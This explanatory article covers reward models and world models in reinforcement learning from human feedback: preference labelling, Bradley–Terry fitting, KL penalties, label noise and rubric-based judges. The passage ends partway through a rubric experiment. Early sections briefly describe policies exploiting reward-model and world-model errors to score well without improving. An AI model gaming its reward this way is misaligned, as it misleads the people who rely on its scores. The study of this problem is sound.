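# Reward models and world models in reinforcement learning from human feedback

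## What reward models and world models are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by trying things out and receiving a numerical score, the reward, for the results. Researchers have used it to train programs that play board games and video games, robots that walk, and the language models behind chatbots. The method needs something that supplies the reward and something that responds to each action. The rules of chess provide both, because they determine who has won and where the pieces stand after a move. In other tasks, one or both may be missing. For example, nobody has a formula for how good a summary is, or a rulebook that lists what can happen when a robot arm pushes a cup.

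When a system has no score for its behaviour, engineers can train a *reward model*, a learned function that scores behaviour by predicting how a person would judge it. It learns mostly from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. When the response to the system's actions is missing, they can train a *world model*, a learned function that predicts what happens next from the situation so far and an action. It learns from records of what followed earlier actions. Both models learn from limited data, so both make errors, and a system trained against them can appear to do well by exploiting those errors. The two subjects share the question of how much harm this does and how far anyone can prevent it.

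### A robot in a maze

A robot in a maze can illustrate nearly all the vocabulary. The maze is a five-by-five grid of cells, and the robot starts in one corner and must reach the exit in the opposite corner. The program that controls the robot is the *agent*, and everything outside the program is the *environment*. At each step the robot is in some *state*, here the cell it occupies, and takes an *action*, which is an attempt to move north, south, east or west. The floor is slippery, so an attempted move succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise leaves the robot in place. A move into a wall always leaves it in place. The environment's *transition model*, which many papers call its dynamics, gives the probability of each next state for every state and action.

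The robot may not know which cell it is in. If its only sensor detects walls on its four sides, two dead ends in different parts of the maze look identical. The sensor's reading is an *observation*, which Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, distinguishes from the state. The state changes according to the environment's own rules, and the observation may show the agent only part of it. The agent therefore has to act on the whole history of what it has observed and done. That history helps even when the robot can see its own cell, because it can use past slips to estimate how slippery this particular floor is.

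A *policy* is the system in training, seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible action. In the starting cell, one policy might try east with probability 0.7 and north with probability 0.3. Letting a policy run produces a *trajectory*, or rollout: the sequence of states (or observations) and actions from start to finish. The chance that the robot's first step takes it one cell east is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, the policy's probability times the floor's. Longer trajectories multiply more of the same factors:

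P(trajectory) = p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

Here s stands for states, a for actions, π for the policy and p for the starting position and the transition model. Training changes only the π factors, because the p factors are properties of the maze.

Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 on the move that takes it out and 0 on every other move. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, usually with a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, that shrinks the later ones:

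G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a run that reaches the exit on its eighth move has a return of 0.9⁷, about 0.48. A run that needs twelve moves has a return of 0.9¹¹, about 0.31, so discounting gives faster runs higher returns. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the average return over all the trajectories the policy might produce.

### What the two models replace

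*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a theoretical paper, calls this set-up without its reward an *environment*, and without its transition model a *task*. Adding a reward model to an environment, or a world model to a task, completes the set-up.

Suppose the owner of the robot in the maze wants it to reach the exit quickly, without scraping the paint or blocking a doorway. These preferences are hard to write as a formula, though anyone could recognise a good crossing on video. A reward model takes the record of a run and returns a number that estimates how favourably a person would judge it. A world model takes the robot's current cell and an action, such as "east", and returns the cell where the robot will end up, or a probability for each cell. If nobody has mapped the maze, engineers can fit a world model to logs of the robot's earlier moves.

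A poor reward model may give a high score to a run in which the robot scraped the paint where the camera couldn't see it, while a poor world model may predict that the robot can drive through a wall. Asking people for preferences does not necessarily correct the world model's error, because an annotator may prefer the run that passes through the wall for being faster, as *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) points out.

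The word "model" can be confusing because in everyday talk about AI "the model" usually means the chatbot, which is the policy. Zhu allows that a policy may be called an "action model", since it predicts actions. Zhu sorts the terms by what each model predicts and from what. A policy predicts the next action from the history. A forward dynamics model, which is a world model in the sense used here, predicts the consequence of an action. An inverse dynamics model predicts which action caused an observed change.

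| | Takes in | Gives out | In the maze | In a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The history so far | A probability for each action | "East 0.7, north 0.3" | The chatbot's reply |
| Reward model | A piece of behaviour | A score | How a person would judge the crossing | How a person would judge the reply |
| World model | The history and an action | What happens next | The cell the robot reaches | The user's next message |

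The survey *World Models* (2026) found no universally accepted definition of "world model" and noted that people apply the label to video generators that do not explicitly represent actions. It recommends separating predictive world models, which forecast future states conditioned on actions, from generative world simulators, which produce realistic footage without necessarily allowing control. Robotics surveys use the term more strictly. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) does not count plausible video alone as a world model, and *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) classes networks that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements as primarily policies. The strict sense is the one that matters for training, because a video of a robot crossing a maze is of little use if it would look the same whichever way the robot turned.

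World models in reinforcement learning often include a reward predictor. Keeping the two separate makes it easier to locate a failure.

### Learning from human feedback in three steps

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a policy on people's judgements when nobody can write the reward down.

The trainers begin by collecting comparisons. They let the robot run, cut two clips from its trajectories, and ask a person which is better. For a chatbot, the person compares two replies to the same prompt. The recorded choice is called a *preference label*. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that comparisons are useful because qualities such as politeness or tone seldom have a single correct response to write out as an example, and because people often find it much easier to pick the better of two replies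 than to compose an ideal one.

Next, the trainers fit a reward model to the labels, usually under the Bradley–Terry assumption that the chance of preferring one behaviour to another depends on the difference between their scores. The reward model is useful mainly because it can score behaviour that no person has looked at, since reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience and nobody can watch all of it.

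The trainers then optimise the policy against the reward model. The policy produces behaviour, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. They can run the three steps once in sequence, or run them all at the same time so that people compare fresh behaviour as the policy changes.

Descriptions of chatbot training often number the steps differently. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts the preparatory training that turns a raw text predictor into a system that answers questions as step one, and combines collecting preference data and fitting the reward model into step two. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI language model that set the standard recipe, used roughly 10,000 examples for the preparatory training, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final optimisation.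 RLHF is now one of several components of training. For mathematics and code, developers also use rewards from a *verifier*, a program or rule that checks an answer directly, for example by running a unit test.

The optimisation step usually includes a penalty for straying from the policy's starting point. Without one, as Liu and colleagues explain, the policy may drift far away and exploit weaknesses of the reward model without getting any better. The usual measure of straying is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new distribution p and an old distribution q over the possible answers y, it is

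KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) × ln[p(y) / q(y)]

and because the logarithm is the natural one, the unit is the *nat*. Take a prompt with only two possible answers, A and B, which the starting policy gives equally often. Training moves the policy to 90% A and 10% B. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 − 0.16, which comes to about 0.37 nats. A policy that has not moved scores zero, and one that always answers A scores about 0.69. The order of the two distributions matters: moving from 90/10 back to 50/50 costs 0.51 nats, not 0.37.

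The trainers maximise the expected reward minus β times this divergence, where β is a number they choose. If the reward model scores A at 1 and B at 0, moving from 50/50 to 90/10 raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.9. With β = 1, this gain of 0.40 slightly exceeds the penalty of 0.37, so the move is worthwhile. With β = 2, the penalty rises to 0.74 and outweighs the gain.

### When a world model is needed

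Optimising a policy against a reward model requires something that supplies the consequences of the policy's actions. The maze robot can drive round the real maze, which takes time and wears out motors, or round a simulated one if somebody has built it. A chatbot trained on single replies needs neither a real environment nor a simulated one.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old text with that token added. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) gives this transition probability 1, and *CPGD* (2025), a paper on training algorithms, omits the transition model for single-turn dialogue. Many RLHF methods simplify further and treat the whole reply as one action. Liu and colleagues call this a contextual bandit, in which the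 learner meets a situation, chooses once, receives a score, and moves on to an unrelated situation. Lambert says there are no state transitions. Whether the action is a token or a whole reply, the trainers have nothing to learn about the environment. Episodes are also short and finite, so trainers usually set the discount factor γ to 1. Judging the reply is still hard, and they need the reward model to do it.

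In *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), the state of a multi-turn conversation is the full history, and the environment's output is the user's next message. No rule determines that message in advance. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes the user as the environment's transition function. The paper uses the term "user simulator", but a language model that predicts a person's next message from the conversation so far fits the definition of a world model.

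Their experiment shows how much the simulated user's quality can matter. They trained copies of one small assistant (three billion parameters) in simulated conversations of up to five turns, with the same judges supplying the reward, and varied only the simulated user. For one simulator, they instructed a language model to play a user; they trained another on what real people had typed to chatbots. In a study with 283 participants, the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 51% of comparisons against the untrained assistant, which was not significantly different from chance, although its reward had risen during training. The assistant trained with the simulator fitted to real users won 58%. On a separate benchmark, the two assistants did not differ significantly in mathematics and coding, where an answer tends to be right or wrong whatever the user says next.

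The same need arises when a language model uses tools. When it runs a command, the output depends on the files, the installed software and the free disk space, none of which its own text determines. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, trains a language world model, which predicts such output as text, for terminals, web searches, phone screens and other settings. Developers could run a real terminal instead, but the team argues that a learned simulator can cover systems where real trials are infeasible, for instance because an operation is irreversible. It can also deliberately create difficult situations, such as an installation that fails halfway because the disk is full.

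The case for world models is older and simpler in robotics. Real objects do not reset themselves after a failed attempt, and collisions cost money.

### Where the two ideas came from

The two kinds of model developed largely separately. The idea of pairing a controller with a learned model of its surroundings goes back at least to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1990 papers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents the best-known modern version, Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), as a revival of them. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 runs of an agent acting at random in a car-racing game. They trained one network to compress each video frame into 32 numbers and another to predict the next compressed frame from the current one, the action and a memory of the past. Neither network received any reward information. A controller with 867 parameters, compared with nearly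 4.8 million in the other two networks combined, then learned to drive in the actual game from their outputs. It averaged 906 points over 100 trials, above the 900 that counts as solving the game, and 632 without the predicting network. In a second game, in which the player dodges fireballs, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the world model's predictions, which they called its dream, and it then worked in the real game.

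Lambert's history of learning rewards from people starts with TAMER, a system in which people scored each of an agent's actions, and treats *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, as central. They collected people's preferences between pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots, and trained agents on the resulting reward model without access to the real score. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions, and between 30 minutes and five hours of human time was enough for most of the standard tasks. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned a backflip, a movement for which it is unclear how anyone would write a reward by hand. The game or physics simulator determined the consequences of each action, so the experiment needed no learned world model, just as Ha and Schmidhuber's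 needed no learned reward. Researchers began applying the preference method to language models in 2019, and when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

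## Training a reward model on human comparisons

When an annotator picks one of two clips of the maze robot, the label records only that choice, but a reward model has to return a number for each clip. To learn these numbers from the choices, most trainers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons.

### From a choice to a score

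The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every item i has a hidden strength pᵢ, a positive number, and that a judge picks item i over item j with probability

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

An item three times as strong as its rival therefore wins three comparisons in four. A neural network's output can be any number, positive or negative, so it is common to write each strength as p = eʳ, where r is an unrestricted score. As Lambert shows, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the winner's strength then gives

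P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

The network learns by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice the person actually made:

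loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose a reward model scores two crossings of the maze at 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a person will prefer the first crossing. If the person does, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the person prefers the second, which had a predicted chance of 31%, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the network's parameters a little in the direction that reduces the loss. Applied directly to the two scores, it would raise the chosen one and lower the rejected one, each by an amount proportional to the probability the model had given to the opposite choice. With a step size of 1, scores of 1.2 and 0.4 would become 1.51 and 0.09 if the human chose the higher-scored run, or 0.51 and 1.09 if the human chose the other. A real network cannot adjust one score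 alone, because the same parameters produce all of them. A label on one pair therefore also shifts the scores of similar behaviour, which is how a reward model can score runs that nobody has compared.

Each label records only a win or a loss, but many labels together also indicate how far apart the scores should be. If 69 people out of 100 prefer the first crossing, the average loss is lowest, at 0.62, when its score is 0.8 higher. A difference of 0 gives a loss of 0.69, and a difference of 3 gives 0.98, because the loss on the 31 dissenting labels is then large. If everyone preferred the first crossing, the loss would keep falling however large the gap became, which is one reason to limit training. According to Lambert, most trainers go through the data only once to avoid overfitting, although *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that further passes can help.

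The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change the predicted probabilities or the losses. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 give the same 69% as scores of 1.2 and 0.4. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so a reply that scores 5 on one question is not necessarily better than a reply that scores 2 on another. This does no harm in principle for a chatbot trained on single replies, because the policy does not choose its prompts and adding a constant to the score of every possible reply to a prompt changes the expected reward of all policies equally.

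### Rewards for steps and scores for whole replies

Christiano and colleagues gave a reward to each time step and added the rewards up over a clip:

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = σ(Σ r(clip 1) − Σ r(clip 2))

If the maze robot's three moves in one clip earn 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and its three moves in another earn 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the totals are 1.2 and 0.4, and the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is again 69%. Because the person judges the whole clip, a single label doesn't show which move deserved the credit. The model can learn this only from comparisons of many clips that combine good and bad moves in different ways. The advantage is that the policy gets a reward at every step, as standard reinforcement learning algorithms expect. The sum has no discount factor, which assumes that the person doesn't care when in the clip something happens.

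Adding 1 to the reward for every step does not change comparisons between clips of equal length, but it can let a robot collect more reward by staying in a maze than by leaving. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to have an average of zero. They also made all episodes the same length, but did so because ending an episode when the robot falls over would give the agent a hint about the task that no person had supplied.

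The usual reward model for language models scores a whole reply. Trainers take an existing language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next token, with a small layer that has a single output. The network reads the prompt and the reply, and the new layer turns the network's internal state at the last token into the score. That state is a list of numbers, called features, and the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA has 4,096 of them. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that, if the features stay fixed, fitting the new layer is logistic regression on the difference between two replies' features. In practice trainers adjust the whole network, so the features change as well. Some newer reward models write out their reasoning in text before they judge.

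### Clips, contractors and 700 labels

Christiano and colleagues ran the three steps of RLHF in parallel. While the policy kept learning, people compared clips of its recent behaviour, and the system refitted the reward model to all the comparisons so far.

Collecting comparisons while the policy trained made a difference. When all the comparisons were collected at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, because it had no labels on the behaviour that the policy later produced. One agent trained this way on the table-tennis game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played the same long volley over and over.

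The people comparing clips were mostly contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task. They could prefer either clip, call the two equally good, or decline to compare them. A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and the system discarded pairs that people could not compare. Answers took three to five seconds on average. The team estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

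"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used an *ensemble* to decide which clips to show people. The ensemble was three copies of the reward model, each trained on a different random resample of the labels. The system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and chose those on which the three copies' predictions varied most. The reasoning is that a label is most useful where the copies disagree, since they have probably seen too little data there. On some tasks this method did worse than choosing pairs at random, and the paper calls it a crude approximation to choosing the pairs whose labels would be most informative.

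They also allowed for careless answers. Under the plain formula, people almost never choose a clip that is far worse, but in practice people misclick at a roughly constant rate however obvious the answer is. So the researchers assumed a 10% chance that the person responds at random, which changes the predicted probability P to 0.9 × P + 0.05. The 69% in the maze example becomes 67%, and no prediction can exceed 95%. Without this allowance, a single misclick on a pair whose scores differ by 8 would produce a loss of about 8, enough to distort training. With it, the loss on any label is at most −ln 0.05, about 3.

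The team measured success by each task's real score, which the agent never saw. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human labels were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. With 1,400 artificial labels, generated from the true reward, the learned reward did slightly better than the true one, perhaps because it also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to reward. Human labels were between half as efficient as artificial ones and equally efficient on most tasks. They were better on one task, where contractors had been told to prefer a four-legged robot that stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint. The human result for each robot task came from a single run, so small differences are weak evidence.

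Atari games were harder. Agents trained on 5,500 human labels improved substantially on most of the seven games, but agents trained on artificial labels never matched those trained on the true score in Space Invaders or Breakout. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human labels could not beat the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing to watch. In the racing game Enduro, training on human labels produced a better agent than training on the true score. The score rewards overtaking, which an untrained agent seldom manages by chance, while people gave credit for any progress towards passing another car.

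### InstructGPT and the team of forty

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected the labels for InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates first took a screening test that measured, among other things, how often they agreed with the researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking replies. Most of the prompts came from customers trying earlier models on OpenAI's website, and over 96% of the data was in English.

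The contractors ranked four to nine replies to each prompt, because a ranking yields many pairs at once. Four ranked replies yield six pairs and nine yield 36, so the 33,000 training prompts produced roughly ten times as many comparisons. Each reply appeared in as many as eight pairs, so the reward model overfitted in a single pass when the team shuffled all the pairs together. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together solved this, and the network then had to process each reply only once. The reward model had six billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, partly because training a reward model of the larger size could be unstable. Before the reinforcement learning step, the team set the arbitrary constant by shifting the scores so that replies written by the contractors averaged zero.

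The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, which had taken no screening test and produced no training data, agreed among themselves on 77.3%. To test whether the reward model had learned individual contractors' preferences, the researchers split the contractors into five groups, trained on four, and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the group left out and 72.4% on the groups used for training. The small gap suggests that the model mostly learned preferences the contractors shared, though they had all passed the same test and followed the same instructions. Other groups of people may differ more.

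A reward model with 72.4% accuracy may still have room to improve, even though it matches labellers about as often as they agree with each other. Suppose every comparison is equally hard and each labeller sides with the majority view 84% of the time. Two labellers then agree about 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), but a model that always predicted the majority view would match a single label 84% of the time. If instead people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, with the same agreement rate, no model can do better than about 73%. The agreement rate alone is not enough to determine which case is closer to the truth.

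*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, reports that its researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons of summaries and 80% of the easiest. When they discussed a pair first, they agreed about 95% of the time. Some of that increase may be conformity, but its size suggests that many disagreements arise because one person overlooked something. The majority view of three labellers matched the researchers' judgment 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeller.

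The instructions given to labelers also affect the labels. For potentially harmful requests, Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A reward model fitted to the training labels therefore reflects the priority on helpfulness.

### Labels written by machines

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, and many newer preference sets rely on AI judges. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, trace the approach to a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues, who trained a reward model on AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. UltraFeedback, a widely used set from 2023, used no human judges. In the commonly used version, according to *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), several language models produced four answers to each of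 64,000 prompts, GPT-4 scored the answers, and two of the four became a preference pair.

A reward model trained on a language model's judgements inherits that model's faults. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that GPT-4 picked the right answer only 86% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and that it favours its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it. Their team at NVIDIA collected judgements from people instead and forbade them to use language models. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Annotators needed relevant degrees for science questions and work experience for code. Three to five people judged each pair of answers, rated one as anywhere from "slightly better" to "much better" than the other, and justified the choice in a sentence or two.

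The team reports a weighted kappa of 0.89 for these labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This is not comparable with the 73% at OpenAI. The team calculated kappa after keeping only the three judgements that agreed best on each pair and discarding pairs on which even those three were far apart, so the figure partly reflects this filtering.

When a program can check the answers, neither human nor AI judges are needed. *CodeScaler* (2026) builds comparison pairs for a code reward model from 24,000 programming problems with verified tests. In each pair, a solution that passes every test is preferred over one that fails any. The solutions come from a policy partway through training, so they range from poor to good. Weak tests would pass wrong solutions and mislabel pairs, so the problems also need to be selected carefully.

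| Preference data | Year | Who chose | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | About 40 contractors | 33,000 training prompts, with 4–9 ranked replies each |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 2022 | Crowd workers | About 161,000 training examples |
| UltraFeedback | 2023 | GPT-4 | 64,000 prompts, with four replies each |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | Over 6,400 vetted annotators | 40,476 pairs |
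| SynPref-40M | 2025 | People and AI judges | 40 million pairs, 26 million kept |

### Better labels or more labels

Estimates of how many labels are wrong vary widely. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic tool for finding suspect labels on five public datasets. It flagged 4% of the human labels in HelpSteer, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, and 6% of GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback, but 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in a dataset drawn from online forums. A flagged label is not necessarily wrong. Such tools look for labels that are out of line with the rest of the data, so they may also miss errors that an AI judge makes consistently.

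Human labels for a simulated robot hand are an even more extreme case. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that 60% of the labels in one dataset and 55% in another contradicted the tasks' programmed reward. The paper treats this as noise, but random clicking would contradict the reward only about half the time, so at 60% the annotators may well have been judging something other than what the programmed reward measures.

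Random errors do less damage than these percentages suggest. If a quarter of all labels flipped at random, the 69% preference in the maze example would appear in the data as 59.5%, and the fitted gap would shrink from 0.8 to 0.38. The better crossing would still score higher, although the trainers would need more labels to be sure of it. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with half of its labels randomised still scored 0.757 on RewardBench, where guessing gives 0.5. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated noisy labellers, which changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels from their noiseless versions. The scaling trend from clean labels persisted with a slightly looser fit, though the paper's theory predicts that the trend takes more comparisons to appear when labels are noisy. Systematic errors are worse because they do not average out, and collecting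 more labels from the same source only makes the reward model more confident in them.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of quality and quantity. The team, at Skywork AI, gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources, and people checked a small part under a strict protocol. AI judges then labelled more pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples and concentrating on the kinds of pair that the current reward model got wrong. After eight rounds and about a million pairs, the team filtered the rest automatically and kept 26 million.

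In tests on an early version of the data, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the initial reward model. Adding filtered pairs improved it steadily, and about 290,000 of them, 1.8% of the set, were enough for an eight-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding the discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the best model's average score across seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many of those labels were wrong in a consistent way.

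A smaller experiment separated the contributions of people and machines. Filtering by AI judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which may be chance, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Adding human-checked examples to the AI judges' instructions raised the score by 0.9 points over AI filtering alone. In a further test, annotators who had only the conversation and the two replies improved the score by 0.4 points, while those who also had written guidance for each pair, a search engine and AI assistants improved it by 3.2. Most of the benefit seems to have come from giving people the means to check an answer. The AI result may soon be outdated, because the team allows that weak judges could explain it and language models have since improved a great deal.

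The number of comparisons still matters once the labels are good, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the starting model. A 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on NVIDIA's 40,476 pairs scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a test that includes replies differing in style. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on Skywork's 26 million pairs scored 92.8%, but another Skywork model of the same size, trained on the same pairs from a different starting model, scored 82.6%.

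In the summarisation project, labels that annotators had marked with low confidence were less useful than the others, but leaving them out generally made the reward model worse. Two recent methods try to avoid having to either keep or discard each label. Pan and colleagues let training leave a set fraction of the data unmatched, so that labels that conflict with those on similar replies have less influence, and *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) gives examples different weights.

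## Reward models that reason, follow rubrics or grade steps

Researchers call the reward models described so far *scalar* because they return one number for a whole reply. They don't explain the number, and scoring the same reply again gives the same result, so repeated runs add no information. Newer designs provide more information but usually cost more. Verifiers don't use learned judgement.

| Design | Input | Output | Training signal | Typical failure |
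|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | Prompt and reply | One number | Which of two replies a judge preferred | High scores for length or formatting |
| Generative reward model | Prompt and one or more replies | Written analysis, then a verdict | Whether the verdict matches a known label | Right verdict for bad reasons; high cost |
| Rubric with a judge model | Prompt, reply and weighted criteria | Share of the criteria met, by weight | Often none, because an existing language model does the checking | Missing or badly weighted criteria |
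| Process reward model | Problem and the solution so far | A score for each step | Labels on single steps | Expensive or wrong step labels |
| Verifier | Answer and a known result or test | Pass or fail | None | No credit or blame for anything outside the check |

### An analysis before the verdict

A generative reward model is a language model that writes an analysis of the replies before it judges them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe one, DeepSeek-GRM, in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. DeepSeek built it on Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The model reads a request and one or more replies, writes principles for judging them, criticises each reply against those principles, and scores each from 1 to 10.

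The training used ordinary preference labels. The team first collected analyses from the untrained model, kept those that ended in the right verdict, and dropped the questions that the model always got right. The team then trained the model on these examples, and afterwards with reinforcement learning, with the model as the policy. An analysis earned +1 if the model gave the highest score to the reply labelled best, and −1 otherwise.

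The team also trained a scalar model from the same starting point on all the compatible data. Averaged over four sets of test comparisons, DeepSeek-GRM picked the better reply 69.9% of the time and the scalar model 68.6%. Without writing principles, DeepSeek-GRM fell to 67.5%. On the test set where one reply is objectively correct, the scalar model did better, with 66.7% against DeepSeek-GRM's 59.8%. The team suggests that DeepSeek-GRM's reasoning was too weak to check such answers thoroughly, while a scalar model may pick up hidden signs of a correct solution.

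### Several verdicts instead of one

A generative model picks its words partly at random, so a second run on the same replies can produce different scores. Averaging several runs reduces this noise. Suppose one reply deserves a 7 and another a 6, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. A single run ranks the better reply higher about 64% of the time. Averaging k runs divides the standard deviation by √k, so the average of eight runs ranks the replies correctly about 84% of the time, and the average of 32 runs about 98%.

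The measured gains were much smaller. With random sampling, DeepSeek-GRM's average accuracy was 67.9% with one run, 70.6% when scores were averaged over eight runs, and 71.0% over 32. Most of the remaining errors therefore seem to recur from run to run, so averaging can't remove them. Part of the gain only recovers accuracy lost to random sampling, since a single run that always took the most likely next word scored 69.9%. Accuracy rose further, to 72.8%, when a second, scalar reward model chose the half of the 32 analyses that looked most reliable.

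Producing 32 verdicts requires computing 32 analyses. Running them in parallel keeps the wait short but doesn't reduce the total computation, and Liu and colleagues say generative models are far less efficient than scalar models of the same size, which limits their use in large-scale reinforcement learning.

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Only When Needed*, save time by reserving long reasoning for uncertain cases. Their model first answers five times without it. If at least four answers agree, the system accepts that answer. Otherwise it writes out several chains of reasoning, and a small separate scorer picks the best. On MATH, a set of competition problems, 58% of items skipped the long reasoning. A 14-billion-parameter version averaged 2.2 seconds per item with 78.4% accuracy, compared with 3.4 seconds and 75.2% when it always reasoned at length. They attribute the higher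 accuracy to avoiding mistakes that unnecessary reasoning introduces on easy items. Replacing the scorer with a majority vote reduced accuracy more, to 72.8%. The method treats agreement as a sign of correctness, so an error that the model makes consistently passes without further checking.

Averaging also assumes that each reply has one true score, but people's ratings often don't fit that assumption. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) examined a public dataset with repeated ratings from 0 to 4 and found that the helpfulness ratings for 43% of replies were at least two points apart. They replaced the scalar output layer with a small diffusion network, the type of network behind many image generators. It turns random noise into a reward in small steps, and 32 draws give a spread of possible rewards. The large language model underneath runs only once per reply, so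 the extra draws add little computation.

The diffusion model averaged 66.2% over five benchmarks, against 62.3% for a scalar model that Wang and colleagues treat as the matched comparison because it used the same training data. The improvement is smaller relative to the existing reward model that supplied their frozen language model, which scored 64.3% with its original scalar layer. The spread of the diffusion model's predicted rewards was more useful for finding doubtful cases. On one benchmark's helpfulness comparisons, accuracy rose from 80.8% to 88.1% when they set aside the 30% of pairs with the most uncertain rewards.

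### Criteria with weights

A rubric turns a request into a list of criteria, and a judge model, usually an existing language model, checks the reply against them. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward as

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics.

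One of their medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood over the first four hours. Three criteria from its rubric, with the weights that the team assigned to each category, are enough to show the calculation:

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 milliequivalents (essential) | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
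| Explains why doctors correct only part of the imbalance at first (important) | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Notes that the readings indicate severe acidosis (optional) | 0.3 | Met | Met |
| Reward | 2.0 in total | 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65 | 1.0 / 2.0 = 0.50 |

Reply B gets half marks without recommending the right dose because a weighted sum lets a reply make up for failing an essential criterion by meeting less important ones. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights brittle, and they got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10.

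They tested the idea by training copies of a seven-billion-parameter language model on medical prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with physician-written criteria, and evaluating them on 1,000 other prompts. The reward was the judge's rating, and the runs differed in the information the judge received.

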